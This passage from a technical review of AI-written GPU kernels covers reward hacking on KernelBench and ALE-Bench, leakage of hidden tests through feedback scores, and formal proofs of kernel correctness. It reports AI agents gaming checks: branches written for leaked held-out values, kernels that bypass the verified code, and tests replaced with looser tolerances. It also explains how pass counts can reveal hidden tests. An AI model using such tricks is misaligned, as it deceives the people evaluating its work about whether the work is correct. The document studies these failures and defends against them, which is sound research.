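A result counted as reward hacking if its visible score improved but its held-out score did not. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results.

The KernelBench figure says little about how many kernels were wrong. If an operation takes 1% of a model's training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by only

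1 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 ÷ 2) = 1.005

Ordinary timing variation can easily hide a 0.5% gain, and a small overhead can cancel it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), who reprint the full study in *SpecBench*, also explain that a kernel counts as a hack if it fails the training test. KernelBench requires only the forward pass, so a kernel can meet all the benchmark's requirements and still be unusable for training. The held-out test measures something useful, but calling every failure "reward hacking" is too broad.

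The gap widened as the searches went on. After 10 steps, the share of KernelBench tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a gain in training speed, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. This fits the idea that later steps exploit the visible test more, but another, simpler reason is that longer searches find a visible gain on more tasks, and only those tasks can add to the gap.

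In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build 30 larger programs, such as compilers and databases. Visible tests covered single features, and hidden tests combined them. The typical gap between visible and hidden test scores grew late in the search with two search methods and stayed fairly flat with a third. None of the methods removed the gap, so more search steps do not reliably fix it.

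### How much the feedback reveals

Feedback helps a model improve its kernels. When Kevin wrote 128 separate kernels per task, it solved 76% of the tasks with a mean speedup of 0.65×. When it wrote the same number in 16 runs of eight attempts, with feedback after each attempt, it solved 82% with a mean speedup of 1.10×.

A developer can safely give the model the full compiler message because it contains no information about the correctness tests. Revealing a failed test input is riskier because the model can add a special case for it, as with the negated inputs in KernelBench-Verified. Mahmud and colleagues include test inputs in the prompt and return the failed cases to the model, which makes genuine repairs easier but means those cases are no longer hidden.

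A score can also reveal hidden tests. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving AlphaEvolve the number or percentage of tests passed, because a program that passes four of five tests is closer to correct than one that passes none. But suppose a program passes all ten hidden tests, and the next version is changed to fail at size 1,025. If the score falls to 90%, one of the hidden tests uses that size.

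A pass or fail result has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. The number of tests passed out of ten has 11 possible values, so it carries up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Over 100 rounds, the number of tests passed can carry up to 346 bits, compared with up to 100 for pass or fail results.

Gallego uses such a count to calculate how far a visible score could exceed a program's true average score. Except with probability β, the excess is at most

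B · √(((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) ÷ (2N))

where B is the range of possible scores, k is the number of bits the feedback can carry, and N is the number of randomly chosen test configurations. Suppose a search has ten rounds and returns one bit in each. To keep the possible excess below a tenth of the range with 95% confidence, the test needs about 530 configurations. If each round returns three speeds, stored as 64-bit numbers, it needs about 67,000.

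These figures cover the worst case. Most of the 64 bits in a measured speed are noise, and a real model will not use all the information it gets. But even with no feedback (k = 0), the formula requires about 185 configurations. Gallego's searches used about three visible configurations and one held-out configuration, so their results can expose a fault but cannot guarantee that a kernel works on other configurations.

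Developers can split the tests into two sets. The model can receive detailed messages from visible tests throughout the search, while hidden tests run once, on the final program. If developers use a hidden test's result to repair the program, they should replace the hidden tests before judging the new version. *Omokage* keeps both the evaluation code and the private test inputs away from the agents. Google Cloud also recommends checking winning programs on held-out data after the search.

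Hidden settings must also be hard to guess. In Gallego's study, three task descriptions accidentally named the held-out configuration, and some models wrote a branch just for it. One description gave the two possible values of a setting as 3329 and 8380417, and GPT-5.5 optimised for both. The kernel passed the held-out test because the model already knew the held-out value. Even without such a leak, a model may know the few values that a published cryptographic standard permits. An input size drawn from 100,000 possibilities is much harder to guess.

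### Remedies that researchers have measured

Gallego reran the three leaky tasks with all three models, once with the held-out setting in the description and once without it. When the description named the setting, four of the nine kernels had a branch for it. None of those four model-task pairs produced such a branch without it in the description. GPT-5.5 did add one on another task without being told the setting, probably because the value is common in a published standard.

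The effect on the held-out results is less clear. Removing the information lowered GPT-5.5's result on one task from 2.31× to 0.68×, which Gallego presents as a weakness that the leak had hidden. But on the same task, Gemini improved from 0.54× to 2.17×, and Opus went from wrong results to correct ones at 2.29×. There was only one search per condition, so chance could explain all three changes.

The Weco AI researchers tested a remedy they call retrospection. The model reviews its earlier changes and scores, looks for signs that it is exploiting the test, and uses any warnings in later attempts. The researchers triggered this review at random or whenever the visible score reached a new best.

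| When the model reviews its work | Reward hacking, KernelBench | Reward hacking, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of the differences are probably due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench but the highest on ALE-Bench. Neither result supports relying on a model to monitor its own search.

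Hidden tests may add little where another check already works well. Gabor and colleagues found that adding held-out tests to an AI judge improved detection only slightly on programming contest problems. Speed tasks are harder for a judge because a kernel with one wrong constant, like Gemini's, looks almost identical to a correct one. Running the neglected branch is a much more reliable way to find the error.

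The evidence for the other remedies is thinner. The Kevin team did not report how often shortcuts occurred before and after its bans. *AMDKernelVault* found that changing the cap on its speed reward made little difference to training, but that comparison does not test whether the cap prevents false results.

Reward hacking can also decline over repeated rounds. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the software around an AI agent and keeps versions that score better. The system uses one score for the agent to raise and a separate one to decide which version of the agent to keep. When successive versions were tested on 38 combinations of kernel and training context, a type of task not used in the selection, later versions exploited the tests less often. The experiment does not show which software changes were responsible, or whether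 separating the two scores caused the decline.

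## Proving that a fast kernel is correct

The wrong constant in Gemini's number-system kernel survived because no test in the search ran the branch that contained it. A proof covers every branch and every input allowed by the specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must compute and under which conditions. The proof shows in logical steps that the code meets the specification, and a separate program, the proof checker, accepts it only if every step is valid.

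In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) of Microsoft Research used AI agents to write kernels with such proofs for all 100 Level 1 tasks in KernelBench. They had already found three more faulty softmax kernels that KernelBench accepts. One lacks a barrier, one skips half of the output, and one stores every value one place too far to the right. Their agents write in Kuiper, a framework for GPU programs that include their own proofs, which translates a program into CUDA after the checker has accepted it.

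### A specification for matrix multiplication

Kuiper's introductory example multiplies an M by K matrix A by a K by N matrix B and uses one thread for each element of the output C. In plain words, the specification for one thread is:

- At the start, the three matrices have the stated sizes. The thread may read A and B, and it alone may write to one element of C, which can contain anything.
- At the end, A and B are unchanged, and that element of C equals the sum of the K products of the matching row of A and column of B.

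M, N and K are variables, so one proof of this code covers every size. The hard part is the loop that adds up the products. The agent has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. In this loop, the invariant is that after *l* passes, the running total equals the sum of the first *l* products. This is true at the start, when the total is 0, and it stays true because each pass adds the next product. After K passes, the total is therefore the sum of all K products. For the row (1, 2) and the column (3, 4), the total goes from 0 to 3 to 11.

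*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) proves a similar kernel correct for any M, N and K, including K = 0. It works in PTX, the lower-level language that CUDA code compiles to. The kernel has 42 instructions and the proof has 1,923 lines.

The proof must also show that the threads together write every element of C. Martínez and Sorensen give a plain CUDA version that starts M · N ÷ 1,024 blocks, rounded down, of 1,024 threads each. The division is exact at KernelBench's size of 4096 by 4096. For a 100 by 100 output, however, the program starts nine blocks, or 9,216 threads, and never writes the last 784 elements. This code therefore cannot be proved correct for all M and N. The programmer would have to start another block and stop the surplus threads, or limit the specification to sizes where M · N is a multiple of 1,024.

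A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory without waiting for each other and at least one of them writes to it. The matrix specification prevents races by assigning each element of C to a single thread. In faster kernels, threads share data and need barriers to make them wait for each other, so the proof has to show that every necessary barrier is in place. In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) describe a matrix kernel of the kind AI writes, about 300 lines long, with one barrier missing. It can pass every test because, on a given GPU, the threads may happen to finish reading before the next write. Their verification system, also called LARK, rejects the kernel and identifies two threads that could race.

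The specification also rules out the memory exploit in Sakana's kernels. Since C can contain anything at the start, a kernel that writes nothing cannot be proved correct, even if C happens to contain the right answer already.

### How the agents solved 100 tasks

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each task, an agent first wrote a kernel in Kuiper and ran KernelBench's tests. It then wrote the specification and the proof. When the checker could not verify a step in the proof, its error message identified that step, and the agent revised the code or the proof.

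All 100 kernels also pass KernelBench's tests at the 0.0001 tolerance. Martínez and Sorensen do not report speedups or separate results for the two models, and they say the kernels are "not yet competitive" with hand-tuned CUDA. The experiment shows that models can write proofs for a wide range of operations, but it does not show that they can do so for the fastest code.

People did much of the work. One of the researchers planned the project and reviewed the solutions, and the agents needed help with some of the larger shared components. Once these were built, a task took about 60 to 150 lines. The program for mean squared error applies a function to each pair of numbers, adds the results and divides the total. Three other loss functions reused this structure with a different first step.

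The agents also tried to avoid the task. Some wrote programs that called the PyTorch reference or bypassed the verified kernel with ordinary CUDA, so the proof did not cover the code that ran. Some replaced KernelBench's test with one that had a looser tolerance. The researchers banned these tricks in writing and sometimes had another agent look for suspicious solutions, but a person still checked each one.

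The researchers also had the checker assume a few steps without proof. These steps concern which resources are visible to which parts of the GPU.

### ProofWright and TensorLean

Kuiper requires new code in its own language. Other projects check kernels written in the usual way.

| Project | Code | What people and AI do | Proofs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProofWright* (2025) | AI-written CUDA for KernelBench Level 1 | AI agents add the annotations and proofs | Memory and thread safety for 74% of kernels, correct output for 14% |
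| Martínez and Sorensen | New Kuiper code for the same tasks | AI agents write code, specification and proof, and a person reviews them | Safety and correct output for all 100 tasks, apart from the assumed steps |
| TensorLean (2026) | Compiled kernels from existing libraries | A developer writes the specification, and software does most of the proof | Safety and correct output for 83 of 149 kernel instances |

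ProofWright proved that 74% of kernels stay within their memory and have no data races, but proved that results are right for only 14%, because the second property is much harder to prove. The 14% are kernels such as activation functions, where each output depends on a single position in the input. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a retrospective on the older tool GPUVerify, explains that its developers chose to prove only the absence of data races because this allowed a high degree of automation. Even so, the automatic solvers they relied on were fragile.

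TensorLean, from Columbia University and the company CertiK, handles much more complex code. Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that it proves a kernel has no data races, finishes, returns a result within the tolerance and leaves all other memory untouched. The 149 instances include every kernel in FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4. The 66 that failed led the team to 38 bugs, 23 of them in FlashAttention.

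One of these bugs was a data race in FlashAttention-4 that had not appeared in 17,760 test runs. Even if those runs were independent, they would show only that the race affects fewer than about one run in 6,000. At one in 6,000, a model with 60 attention layers would hit the race about once every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), because it makes 60 attention calls per token.

LARK had a similar result on a smaller sample, proving nine of ten production kernels from popular programs for serving language models correct. The tenth had a previously unknown data race. AI agents write LARK's proofs after people have checked its description of the GPU and of each operation. On benchmark tasks, GLM 5.3 completed proofs for 10 of 12 single operations, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed proofs for all five fused operations.

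### Proofs about numbers without rounding

LARK, the proofs by Koska and colleagues, and most of the Kuiper proofs treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. Martínez and Sorensen report exact floating-point specifications for only 14 tasks, although their list marks 22. The proofs for the other tasks, including every matrix multiplication and convolution, guarantee the right formula but set no limit on rounding error.

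A proof that a kernel is correct for real numbers can miss serious errors. The variance formula in GPT-5.5's GroupNorm kernel is correct for real numbers, so such a proof would succeed even though the formula is numerically unstable.

Koska and colleagues reply that rounding only matters once a kernel computes the right formula, and that the acceptable error depends on how people use the result. Zhang, Nie and colleagues leave rounding to ordinary tests. Both positions are reasonable if someone runs ordinary tests that check the rounding error.

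Martínez and Sorensen argue that the tests themselves are unreliable. Their example is a simple matrix-vector multiplication that adds 1,048,576 products from left to right. KernelBench rejected it because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. They attribute the difference to the order of addition and say it is unclear which result is more accurate.

Their follow-up suggests that PyTorch's result was the more accurate one. When they switched to Kahan summation, which tracks the amount lost in each rounding, the difference fell to about 0.03. They describe the outputs as "of order one", but inputs between 0 and 1 would give outputs averaging about 262,000. At that size, 0.03 is roughly the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers, and KernelBench's tolerance is about 26. The test had correctly detected a loss of accuracy, which the specification could not reveal because it was the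 same for both versions.

TensorLean first proves that the formula has no algebraic error, then calculates a separate limit on the rounding error and checks that the total error is within the tolerance.

Another approach is to prove that the floating-point operations themselves match. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, did this in FP32 for 30 KernelBench problems.

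| Model | Output proved | Safety proved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

Their checker caught two errors that proofs over real numbers would miss: a ReLU that returned −0 for an input of −0, where the reference returns +0, and a softmax that ignored NaN when finding the largest number in a row.

Such strictness is a drawback because it makes the order of addition part of the specification, and fast kernels often need to change that order. One of the 30 problems is the matrix-vector task that Martínez and Sorensen discuss. If its specification requires adding from left to right, the proof could certify the same calculation that failed KernelBench's test.

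Browne and colleagues leave functions such as the exponential undefined. Their proof shows only that the kernel and the reference apply the same function to the same number, so it assumes that both use the same implementation when they run.

### Specifications that useless code can meet

Suppose a specification for softmax requires only that the outputs are positive and that each row adds up to 1. A kernel that fills each row of length *n* with 1/*n* meets this specification without reading the input, so a proof of its correctness would be valid even though the kernel is useless.

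Martínez and Sorensen say their agents seldom wrote weak specifications when the instructions were clear, though they give no count. Their main defence against weak specifications is human review. A specification is easier to review than a kernel because it is shorter and people can reuse it. They also scan for commands that skip a proof, and suggest comparing several specifications written independently. In TensorLean, the specifications are about a fifteenth as long as the kernel code (10,278 lines against 151,285), which is still a lot to review.

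A proof can also be valid without showing that the kernel works. If a mistake in the description of the GPU meant that no kernel could finish, the statement "every run that finishes gives the right answer" would be true of all kernels, including incorrect ones. Koska and colleagues therefore also prove that every permitted launch has at least one run that finishes.

Reviewers also need to check which side effects a specification allows. The printed Kuiper specification for mean squared error allows the program to overwrite the predictions. *KernelMutate* treated similar behaviour in a CUDA-L1 ReLU kernel as a fault. The Kuiper specification discloses the overwriting, so a caller who reads it can copy the predictions first.

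A proof cannot determine what the task's designer meant. In KernelBench's hinge-loss task, for example, someone still has to decide whether the targets belong to the rows or the columns.

### The compiler, the GPU and the checker

A Kuiper proof applies to a running kernel only if Kuiper's translation, NVIDIA's compiler and the GPU all work correctly. Martínez and Sorensen accept this, but point out that all kernels share these components, which means that many people examine them and any fix helps everyone. A test tolerance, by contrast, must be chosen separately for each benchmark.

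TensorLean removes part of the risk by checking the compiled PTX, and two of the bugs it found were compiler errors. Users still have to trust the last step, from PTX to the GPU's own instructions.

The mathematical description of the GPU can also be incomplete. LARK assumes unlimited memory, so its proofs do not rule out writes beyond the end of an array and might miss a fault like the shared-memory overflow in Wafer's 104× kernel.

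Proof checkers also have bugs. LARK, TensorLean, and Koska and colleagues all use the proof checker Lean. Its creator, de Moura, describes two investigations of such bugs in August 2026. In response, Lean now includes four additional checkers, and one command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). A proof that exploits a bug in one checker is unlikely to pass the others. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) still recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code.

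### The cost in speed

Proofs do not slow a kernel down, because they are removed before it runs. Martínez and Sorensen note that people had already used Kuiper to write matrix multiplications as fast as unverified versions of the same code. Some of these Kuiper kernels were competitive with NVIDIA's library. Their agents' kernels are slower because the agents aimed for correctness first. The researchers expect to close the gap by fusing operations and tuning settings automatically, but have not yet shown this for the 100 tasks.

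Fast code needs longer proofs. Koska and colleagues' simple matrix multiplication took about 46 lines of proof per instruction. A version that uses the H100's Tensor Cores and copies data in the background took about 173 lines per instruction (16,973 lines for 98 instructions).

Developers can keep more of a kernel's speed by proving only that it is safe, rather than fully correct. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) reports 2.118 quadrillion operations per second on NVIDIA's B200 for code with proofs of memory and barrier safety. These proofs remove the need for runtime checks, but a kernel that subtracts where it should add could still be proved safe.

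TensorLean avoids the trade-off by starting from kernels that experts have optimised. But none of these proofs covers the measured running time, so a benchmark still needs a reliable timer.
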